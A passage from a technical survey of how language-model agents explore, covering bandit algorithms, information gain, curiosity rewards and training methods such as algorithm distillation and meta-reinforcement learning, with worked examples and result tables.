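With three places, the regret of Arumugam and Griffiths's agent grew almost linearly when it used GPT-4o, but the agent matched exact PSRL when it used o1-mini, a reasoning model. Reflexion gave up after failed attempts to swim upstream, although three failures in a row happen 27% of the time at these odds. ICRL settled for the small reward in 60% of runs. When Arumugam and Griffiths added a fourth place, their agent's regret grew linearly even with o1-mini.

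In the lock task, one observation establishes a fact that fits in a short sentence. In the river task, the text has to include counts, and a hypothesis has to give a probability and a reward for every combination of place, action and next place, which is 36 numbers for three places and 64 for four.

The model made errors at each stage. It kept assigning noticeable probability to moves that could not happen, and invented rewards for them. With the prior used for three places, ten identical results should bring the expected probability of that result to 98%. The update call occasionally dropped a move from the text, which could stop the agent from ever learning the route upstream. The action call often chose badly even when the hypothesis was accurate, because it misread probabilities or undervalued the distant reward. These bad choices are planning failures, which better exploration would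 not fix. Both models date from 2024, and an agent that can run code could do the counting and planning exactly.

### Choosing the most informative question

Posterior sampling also wastes attempts on the lock. With seven codes left, entering 0-2-3 cannot open it but tests three candidates for the middle digit at once. An agent that used such guesses would need about 2.6 more attempts on average, while posterior sampling needs four. Posterior sampling never enters 0-2-3 because that code is not the best one under any remaining hypothesis.

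Bayesian experimental design chooses actions or questions by their expected information gain. For a question about an unknown cause, this is

gain = H(answer) − Σ p(cause) × H(answer | cause)

where H is entropy in bits, as in the disagreement score of Shyam and colleagues.

Suppose a customer's laptop will not charge. The agent assigns a 50% probability to a faulty charger, 25% to a faulty battery and 25% to a faulty charging port. It can ask whether the laptop charges with another charger, which should happen only if the charger is at fault, or whether it runs on mains power with the battery removed, which should happen only if the battery is at fault. Customers give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

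For the first question, the chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the cause would reduce this to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 forecast, so the gain is 0.53 bits. For the second, the chance of a yes is 30%, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits. The first gain is larger, so the agent should ask about the charger.

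| Agent's beliefs (charger, battery, port) | Gain from asking about another charger | Gain from asking about mains power |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.53 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.36 bits |

If the model wrongly assigned an 80% probability to the battery, the ranking would reverse. Leaving a cause off the list does more harm than misjudging its probability. If the wall socket is dead, a customer who answers correctly will say no to both questions, and an agent with the first set of beliefs will be 75% sure of a faulty port. No question can correct this, because the formula assigns no value to revealing a cause that isn't on the list.

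Arumugam and Griffiths ran into this problem when they tested their posterior-sampling agent on a simulated customer-service task. The agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest fixes, starting from a list of likely causes that GPT-4o had written, which sometimes omitted the true cause. Even so, no competing agent did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, posterior sampling did far better than the others. That second comparison gives posterior sampling an advantage, because the competitors had no such list, so it is better evidence of how much a missing hypothesis hurts performance than of how the methods compare.

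The calculation can also require many model calls. An agent that asks separately for the probability of each answer under each cause needs 200 calls to compare ten questions under 20 causes. Arumugam and Griffiths tried a shortcut in which the model directly estimates each action's expected regret and information gain. Their software then weighs the two using Russo and Van Roy's rule. On the lock, this takes 20 calls per digit, or about 60 per attempt with updates, compared with five for posterior sampling.

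The extra calls lowered regret on the lock. The agent also solved a version of Russo and Van Roy's informative-button bandit with ten arms instead of 1,000. In ten runs, it pressed the button first and then chose the good arm, which the posterior-sampling agent could not do. However, the rule depends on numbers the model makes up when prompted. If the model wrongly estimates that an action would reveal nothing, the agent has little reason to try it and discover the mistake.

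### Rewarding failed predictions

An agent can avoid estimating information in advance by scoring each observation afterwards and learning which actions lead to high scores. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, do this in a text-based game where water turns seeds into plants, and plants feed baby animals until they grow. The system has three parts:

- The Statistician, a language model, predicts what will happen after an action, given a list of written hypotheses about the game.
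- The Scientist, a second language model, proposes changes to the hypotheses.
- The Experimenter, a small neural network, chooses actions and learns from a curiosity reward.

The software accepts a new list of hypotheses if the list makes the latest observations more likely under the Statistician's predictions. If the list makes them less likely, the software still accepts it with a probability equal to the likelihood ratio, so a list that makes the observations half as likely has a 50% chance of acceptance. Accepting some of these less likely lists helps the search escape from poor explanations.

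Levy and colleagues tested three rewards. The first is prediction error. The second is learning progress, measured here by how much the Statistician's log-probability for a result changes when the hypotheses change. The third averages learning progress over six types of event that the researchers defined by hand. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved predictions over the whole run, compared with having no hypotheses. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect prediction.

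| How the system collected observations | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Same mix of events as the test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Prediction error worked better than learning progress, the reverse of the result on Bhaskara and Wang's grid with static. In this game, complicated events are harder to predict mainly because their descriptions are longer, so seeking out prediction errors led the Experimenter to the events worth learning about. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to hold in more complex environments, and the noisy-TV problem still applies. The learning-progress agent mostly collected observations of itself moving around, and nearly all of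 the Scientist's hypotheses were about that movement.

The prediction-error reward tends to correct wrong hypotheses, because their bad predictions lead to more tests. The correction may not last, since the software evaluates each new list only on the latest 150 observations and can lose what it learned earlier.

The hypotheses were also less useful than the scores suggest. When the Statistician used hypotheses from the prediction-error run, the correct result was among its top three predictions in 74% of cases for plants, 29% for large animals and 2% for small ones. Fine-tuning the same model on the same observations gave 100% for every type. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped with growing anything, partly because the Scientist had copied examples into them instead of stating general rules.

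WorldLLM leaves its language models' weights unchanged but trains the Experimenter's, so Amayuelas and colleagues are only partly right to count it among the systems that can be curious without weight changes. Training the Experimenter took 1.44 million actions, 3,600 in each of 400 rounds, and the reward for each action depends on a prediction from the language model.

### Counting changes of mind

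*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to data analysis. The system receives a dataset without a research question, proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them, and looks for results that change the model's belief.

It measures belief by repeated sampling. Before a test, the model answers n times whether the hypothesis is true, and k₁ of the answers are yes. After seeing the result, it answers n more times, with k₂ yeses. The two beliefs are then

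before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's belief distributions before and after it sees a result. Averaged over all the results the agent expects, it equals the expected information gain. AutoDiscovery computes it only for the result that occurred, and counts a discovery only if the average belief crosses 50%.

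Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the test, for an average belief of 75%. If it answers yes 2 times out of 10 afterwards, the average falls to 50%, which is just low enough to count as a surprise. If it answers yes 3 times, the average is 55% and the system records no surprise, although the model now rejects the hypothesis 70% of the time. This happens because the formula gives the old answers as much weight as the new ones.

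The system uses token sampling to measure the model's probability of answering yes, but the way it samples affects the result. It samples at temperature 0.7, which would raise an 80% probability of a yes to 88%. The width of the distribution also depends on how often the system asks. With 80 yeses in 100 answers instead of 8 in 10, the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.04, although the model has learned nothing new.

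A tree search decides what to test next. Each hypothesis is a branch from an earlier one, and the search follows the branch with the highest value of

(surprises in the branch / tests in the branch) + C × √(2 ln(tests in the parent branch) / tests in the branch)

This again applies UCB, with lines of research as the arms. The search favors branches it has rarely tried, but it does not estimate how surprising a test's result will be before running it.

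With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, the system found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods using the same model, GPT-4o. Independent sampling of hypotheses was among the weakest of these methods. In a separate study, people with advanced degrees in science or engineering found 67% of the system's discoveries surprising, compared with 11% when the system prompted the model directly to classify results as surprising or not. If the system collected ten answers before and ten after each test, measuring belief would take 10,000 model calls per dataset, plus the calls that design and run the tests.

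The score rewards mistakes in the model's beliefs, so a fact that specialists have known for years counts as a discovery if the model had it wrong. The system also measures the belief about each hypothesis separately, without earlier findings in the prompt, so after one surprising result, a slightly reworded hypothesis can count as surprising again. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes this criticism and finds that keeping beliefs fixed overstates progress and wastes tests on areas where there is little left to learn.

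### A confidence bonus on the model's own scores

The methods so far rely on the model to state its beliefs or probabilities. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, instead count how often the agent has taken each action in similar situations. Their agent chooses tools from a list. Just before each choice, the software reads the model's hidden state u, a list of numbers that encodes the task and everything the agent has done so far, and scores each tool a by

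score(a) = θₐ · u + α × √(uᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ u)

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. Aₐ records the situations in which the agent has used the tool. The software takes the highest-scoring tool, observes a reward r, and updates that tool's record:

Aₐ ← Aₐ + u uᵀ,  bₐ ← bₐ + r u,  θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ

Aₐ starts as the identity matrix and bₐ starts as the model's numerical representation of the tool's name, so the first choices draw on information already in the model.

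Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and α is 1. If the agent has used a tool 99 times in the situation (1, 0), the bonus there has fallen from 1 to 0.1. In the situation (0, 1), where it has never used the tool, the bonus is still 1. The agent can therefore treat a tool as well tested in one kind of task and still explore it in another, without choosing at random.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's chosen tools that were correct with the share of the correct tools that it chose. ReAct is the same agent without learning, and CLIN writes lessons into a text memory after each task.

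| Model and method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ReAct | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-4B, CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ReAct | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| Mistral-7B, CLIN | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, OLIVIA | 0.420 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.352 |

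OLIVIA came first in seven of the eight comparisons. It received both feedback and an exploration bonus, so its gain over ReAct combines the effects of the two. Yu and colleagues report that a moderate α worked best, which suggests that the bonus helped. The feedback was unusually good because after every choice the software checked the tool against a list of correct ones, which a deployed agent would rarely have.

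The method needs no extra model calls, but it needs access to the hidden states, which companies do not normally provide for their commercial models. If the model's initial preference for a tool is wrong, feedback soon outweighs it. A more persistent error arises when two situations that require different tools have nearly the same hidden state. The bonus then shrinks for both, and the agent stops exploring before it has learned to tell them apart.

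### When a plain bandit algorithm is enough

When a formula of this kind supplies the uncertainty estimate, the language model may contribute little except a numerical summary of the text. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, tested whether the language model could be left out. Their simpler alternative, LinUCB, uses the same kind of bonus as OLIVIA but takes as input either numerical data or an embedding, a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text.

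They also built an agent that gets its uncertainty from the language model. It asks for the expected reward of each arm several times at temperature 0.6 and picks the arm with the highest value of

average answer + β × standard deviation of the answers

Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that this standard deviation mixes the model's ignorance with ordinary sampling noise. At temperature zero, the answers would normally agree and the bonus would disappear. Raising the temperature would increase the bonus without changing what the agent knows. If the model gives the same wrong answer about an arm every time, that arm gets no bonus. Asking five times about each of 77 arms would also take 385 calls per decision, so a second version covers all the arms in one prompt.

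The table shows total regret in simulated film recommendation, averaged over five runs, for different ways of computing the reward.

| Reward depends on | LinUCB | Model picks the arm | Repeated estimates, separate | Repeated estimates, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Numbers, linear formula | 36.6 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
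| Numbers, polynomial formula | 351.9 | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Numbers, piecewise formula | 181.6 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Numbers, sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

The language model clearly helped in the first row, where the agent had to interpret text. In the second row, the differences were about as large as the reported spread between runs. On numerical rewards, LinUCB was best or close to it in two of four cases, and no language-model method won consistently.

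Text input alone did not justify using a language model either. In tasks that involved sorting bank customers' complaints into 77 categories, or questions into 6 or 50, LinUCB with embeddings often matched or beat the language-model agents at a fraction of the cost. The joint version did especially badly with the 77 similar categories.

Berdica and colleagues therefore suggest a two-step check. If judging the reward requires understanding a text beyond its similarity to other texts, a language model is probably worth using. If that is unclear, the builder can run LinUCB with embeddings of increasing size. Very short embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers learned fast but levelled off at low accuracy, while embeddings of up to 768 numbers learned more slowly and ended higher. If a short or medium-sized embedding comes close to the language model's accuracy, the extra calls to the model are not justified.

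The language models in these tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might widen the gap where understanding matters. The check also applies only to bandits, where one choice does not change the next situation, and not to tasks like the lock or the river, where the agent has to plan several steps ahead to learn anything useful.

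## Training models to explore

An explicit exploration rule has to run alongside the model in every task. Training can instead change the model's weights so that it explores without such a rule. In a new task, the trained model still learns only from its prompt.

A model can score well on new tasks for several reasons. Suppose it trains on bandits whose best arm is usually the third. It may learn to pull the third arm, or it may learn a routine, such as trying every arm twice and then keeping the leader. It explores epistemically only if it keeps testing an arm while the results leave doubt about it. Moving the best arm would lower the score of a model that always pulls the third. The fixed routine would do worse if the arms were harder to tell apart, because two trials per arm would no longer be enough.

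### Imitating a learner instead of an expert

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had a network learn to explore by imitating another program while that program was still learning. Their method has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm separately on many tasks, from its first clumsy attempts until it has mastered each one, and save everything it observed, did and earned.
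2. Train a transformer to predict each action in these records from everything that came before it.
3. Give the transformer a new task, let it choose the actions, and add the results to its prompt.

The actions in each record get better as the learner gains experience. To predict them, the network has to infer how the learner would change its behaviour in response to its results. Records of experts contain no such change. Suppose an expert knows which of ten arms is best and pulls it 100 times in a row. In records like this, every pull repeats the first, whatever the reward. A network trained on them would guess an arm in a new bandit and stay with it, and the guess would be right one time in ten. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer avoids this problem by training on labels that identify the best arm, but algorithm distillation needs only the learner's own record.

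Laskin and colleagues trained a network on UCB's records from ten-armed bandits in which the best arm was odd-numbered 95% of the time. They then tested it on bandits in which the best arm was even-numbered 95% of the time. The network still did nearly as well as UCB, whereas a network trained on expert records did poorly on both versions. Algorithm distillation had evidently taught the first network to follow the rewards and not just to prefer certain positions. The test doesn't show that the network learned more than a fixed routine, because a player who tried all ten arms in turn and kept the best would also pass.

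The method also worked in tasks with several steps. One was a 9-by-9 version of the dark room that Lee and colleagues later used. The agent starts in the centre and has 20 moves per episode, so it can visit at most 20 of the other 80 squares. A full search takes at least four episodes, and the agent has to remember where it has already looked. In another version, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and door can be in 6,561 combinations of positions, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The network came close to the best possible score on combinations that were mostly new to it, while the network trained to imitate experts failed to learn in most of the environments.

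The network can even learn faster than the learner it imitates. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each record, the learner appeared to improve about ten times as fast, and the network picked up this faster learning. The main limitation is that the prompt had to hold two to four episodes for near-optimal learning, and many tasks have episodes far longer than 20 moves.

### Teaching a language model to imitate UCB

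In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. They wrote out games played by UCB as text, with 50 games of 300 or 1,000 rounds for each type of bandit, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice. They then tested the model on 16 kinds of bandit with 5 or 20 arms, and on recommending films to users who had not appeared in training.

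The table shows each system's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other systems that it wins. A system wins a comparison on a task if its reward over 30 runs is significantly higher than the other system's. Inconclusive comparisons do not count as wins.

| System | Bandits | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history in the prompt | 27.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best type of prompt | 60.0% | 64.3% |
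| Flash trained on UCB, full history | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| Flash trained on UCB, summary figures | 28.3% | 89.3% |
| UCB (LinUCB for films) | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Training made Flash better than the larger Pro model on both kinds of task. The film result, which looks the more impressive, depended heavily on software. The software's summary gave an estimated rating and an uncertainty bonus for every film, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the film with the highest total. Before training, Flash won 46.4% of comparisons when given the same figures, so the training mainly taught it to act on a measure of uncertainty that the software supplied. When it had to work from the full history, its win rate was only 28.6%.

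The bandit result is better evidence that the model itself learned something like UCB, because the full history worked best there and the model had to extract the averages and pull counts from it.

Predicting UCB's choices is still not the same as exploring like UCB. In the bandits that paid 1 or 0, UCB had chosen the best arm in 65% of rounds after 1,000 rounds. A model that always picked the leading arm could therefore predict most of UCB's choices and never explore. How regret grows over time is a better guide. Nie and colleagues fitted each player's regret to the formula

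regret ≈ λ (ln T)^α / Δ + βT + constant

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. A player that gets stuck on a worse arm has a β above zero. The trained Flash model achieved sublinear regret, with β close to zero, while the much smaller Gemma models stayed in the linear regime with nearly every method.

The researchers also trained Flash only on easy bandits, which had five arms and a best arm that gave a reward 50 percentage points more often than the others. They then tested it on hard bandits, which had 20 arms and a best arm with only a 20-point advantage. Its win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. Hard bandits need more trials per arm than easy ones, so this is some evidence that Flash didn't just learn a fixed routine. But even a routine of trying every arm once might beat an untrained model that neglects most of them.

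Across all 16 kinds of bandit, training on the easy games gave a win rate of 54.5% and training on the hard ones gave 65.6%, so the benefit depended partly on which games the model trained on. Every test used the same kinds of problem as the training, so it is unclear whether the model would explore a codebase any better. In the solution-injection experiments, narrow fine-tuning made agents less likely to use unexpected findings.

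### Naming the right option and choosing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes three failures behind poor exploration in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The most widespread problem was greediness. In bandits with ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. After about ten rounds, they hardly tried any new arms. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the arms.

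The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it tended to repeat the most common action in its prompt, even if that action brought little reward. When given a constructed record that repeated one action many times, the model chose the most frequent action in 96% of cases. The largest model did so in 14% of cases but was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, since programs that learn by imitation are known to copy earlier actions.

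They call the third failure the knowing–doing gap. They instructed the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and choose accordingly. Its calculation ranked the right arm first in 87% of cases. In those cases, it still chose the "greedy" option 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the right arm only 21% of the time.

"Greedy" here means choosing the arm with the highest UCB score among those the model had already tried. That choice is wrong only when an untried arm has the highest score overall. So in each greedy error after a correct calculation, the model ranked an untried arm first in its own text and then chose one it had already tried.

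#### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action, and the bandit returns a reward. The algorithm makes both the reasoning and the action more likely if the rewards from that round and all later rounds are better than expected. A pull that returns no reward can therefore still become more likely if it leads to better choices later.

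Training lowered regret in both models. The share of arms that the smallest model tried fell at first but was 12% higher after 30,000 updates. In records with few repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still favored that action in records with many repetitions. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained model that used it. Doubling the output limit to 512 tokens raised the smallest model's performance to that of the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

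Because the trained models still explored too little, the researchers compared seven additions, including epsilon-greedy choice, a summary of the record and a vote among several answers. The addition that helped most, and one of the simplest, was having software try every arm once before the model started choosing. With this change, the largest model came close to UCB without any training. Its main weakness was therefore in collecting results, since it could use them well enough once it had them.

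Another addition gave the model an extra point in training whenever it tried an action for the first time. This raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret. But the bonus doesn't distinguish an arm pulled once from one pulled a hundred times, so it rewards novelty rather than the reduction of uncertainty. Seeking out untried actions suits a game with ten arms and 50 rounds, but it would waste most of the player's moves in Little Alchemy 2, where nearly all combinations fail.

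Imitation worked better than training on reward. After fine-tuning on 32,000 of UCB's games, the smallest model had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training examples included written reasoning. But for most tasks people give to agents, there is no proven exploration strategy to imitate.

### Rewarding an attempt for what it teaches

Meta-reinforcement learning needs no such example. It trains a model on many tasks with a reward for learning each new one quickly. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied it to language-model agents that get several attempts at the same task. In standard reinforcement learning, each attempt earns credit only for its own result. Their method, LaMer, also gives it credit for later attempts:

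credit = reward in this attempt + γ × reward in the next + γ² × reward in the one after, and so on

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later attempts count.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a parcel from one of four lockers. In each attempt, it can either open one locker or use the attempt to read a register that shows where the parcel is. The agent remembers its first attempt and stops once it has the parcel.

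| First attempt | Success in the first attempt | Success within two attempts | Credit with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a locker | 25% | 50% | 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Read the register | 0% | 100% | 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

If only the current attempt counts, reading the register earns no credit because it never succeeds the first time, and training makes it rarer. If both attempts count, reading the register earns more credit than opening a locker, unless the discount factor γ is below one third, in which case opening a locker earns more.

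#### What the agents learned

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a method called LaMer, which gave the model three attempts per task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection with a plan for the next attempt, and it earned credit for the reflection if that attempt succeeded. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, using the same number of attempts in training. The tasks were Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; MineSweeper on a 6-by-6 board with three mines; and Webshop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a description.

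| Task and training | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, standard | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, standard | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, standard | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better later, as in the locker example. After losing its first game of MineSweeper, it won the second 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the standard agent. Memory explains part of this difference, because the standard agents in the table did not see their earlier attempts. When they could see those attempts, their success rate within three attempts rose to 60.4% on MineSweeper and 47.9% on Sokoban, but fell slightly on Webshop.

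These gains may come from more informative first attempts or from better use of their results. Sokoban suggests better use, because the prompt shows the whole board and all the rules. An attempt can't uncover anything hidden, so the 12-point gain has to come from correcting planning mistakes. In MineSweeper, the agent replays the same board, and a lost game reveals a mine whether or not the agent was trying to find one. Giving the same agent first games played by LaMer and by the standard agent would separate the two explanations. If it did better in its second game after reading LaMer's, LaMer's first games would be more informative.

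LaMer won more MineSweeper games with only its reflections in memory (80.5% within three attempts) than with only the full record of its past moves (69.5%). The reasoning in the reflections was not always sound. One published example recommends opening a cell because it is not next to any opened cell, then describes the same cell as next to an opened cell marked 2.

LaMer's advantage carried over to somewhat different tasks. It stayed about 10 points ahead on the hardest Sokoban boards, which had more boxes than those in training, and about 5 points ahead on the MineSweeper boards with the most mines. In a simulated household, the agents trained on four kinds of chore, such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it away. On two new kinds of chore, LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the standard agent.

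Those leads of 23 and 14 points are about as large as LaMer's leads on some of the familiar chores, such as its 22-point lead on cleaning. LaMer had learned something that works beyond its training tasks, but the new chores take place in the same kind of house and use similar commands, so a routine of looking around first and acting later would transfer to them equally well. A stronger test would vary how much the agent already knows. Given a correct map of the house, an agent that looks around because it lacks information should stop, while one with a fixed routine would continue.

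The best discount (γ) also varied by task. It was 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 on MineSweeper. Training took about twice as long as with the standard method, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

### Learning to predict the environment's replies

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train an agent to imitate recorded runs. A run in a computer terminal alternates between the agent's commands and the terminal's replies, but the usual training adjusts the model only to predict the commands. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained it to predict the replies as well. After a command that lists the files in a folder, for example, the model also learns to predict the list. Their method, ActObs, minimises

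−(Σ ln p(command token) + λ × Σ ln p(reply token)) / (number of command tokens + λ × number of reply tokens)

Here, the command tokens include the agent's written reasoning. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual training, and the standard version of ActObs sets it to 1. The method needs no extra data, because the replies are already in the records.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal runs, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning with GRPO on 2,392 other tasks. They tested the resulting models on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 225 code-editing exercises, a type of task that neither training stage included.

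| Model and what it first learned to predict | Terminal: pass@1 | Terminal: pass@16 | Code editing: pass@1 | Code editing: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, commands only | 5.6% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 20.4% |
| 4B, commands and replies | 7.2% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 25.3% |
| 8B, commands only | 12.3% | 23.6% | 12.7% | 28.4% |
| 8B, commands and replies | 11.0% | 27.0% | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The smaller model's improvement on code editing is the clearest gain. On the terminal tasks, the larger model became less reliable in a single attempt but solved 24 tasks instead of 21 within 16 attempts. That difference is less than two standard errors, which cover only the variation between attempts. Retraining the models or choosing other tasks could change it further.

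The difference appeared only after reinforcement learning. Before it, the larger model did slightly worse with ActObs, solving 7.9% of terminal tasks in one attempt compared with 9.2%. Reinforcement learning usually narrows a model's token distribution, but the ActObs models kept more of the spread, mostly in the later parts of commands, such as file paths and options. Extra randomness does not explain the result, because raising the other model's temperature until its entropy matched changed no pass@k score by more than 0.7 points and led to no additional solved tasks.

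#### Prediction and exploration

The usual training made the models worse at predicting terminal replies, while ActObs preserved this ability. Predicting the environment is the first of Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions for a curious agent. But an ActObs agent does not write down what it expects before it acts, and its training does not reward commands for being informative. Any effect on exploration must therefore be indirect, through what the model learned about the consequences of commands.

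Two controls address whether the model learned from those consequences. Training the larger model on replies from other runs instead of the true replies cut its single-attempt success from 7.9% to 3.7%, so false consequences hurt performance. But training it on unrelated computer logs gave 7.9%, the same as training on the true replies. Zhang and colleagues report these controls only for the stage before reinforcement learning, whereas the benefit of ActObs appears after it. Applying the same reinforcement learning to the model trained on unrelated logs would show whether the true replies are responsible for that benefit.

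The agents' behaviour suggests that ActObs mainly made repeated attempts less alike. Judges who did not know which method produced each run found 1.5 to 1.9 different strategies per solved task for all the methods. In a closer review of 12 successes on tasks where the methods differed, eight came from varied attempts at the same general procedure, two from trying other settings and two from persistence.

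In one successful run, the agent did test systematically. It had to start a virtual machine that failed to boot, and it changed one setting at a time. It raised the memory from 128 to 512 megabytes and then to 1,024, which worked. This behavior is consistent with using each failure to choose the next trial, but one run isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

Agents from both kinds of training became much better at reacting to failure. Before reinforcement learning, they repeated exactly the same command after about half of their errors, compared with less than 1% afterwards.
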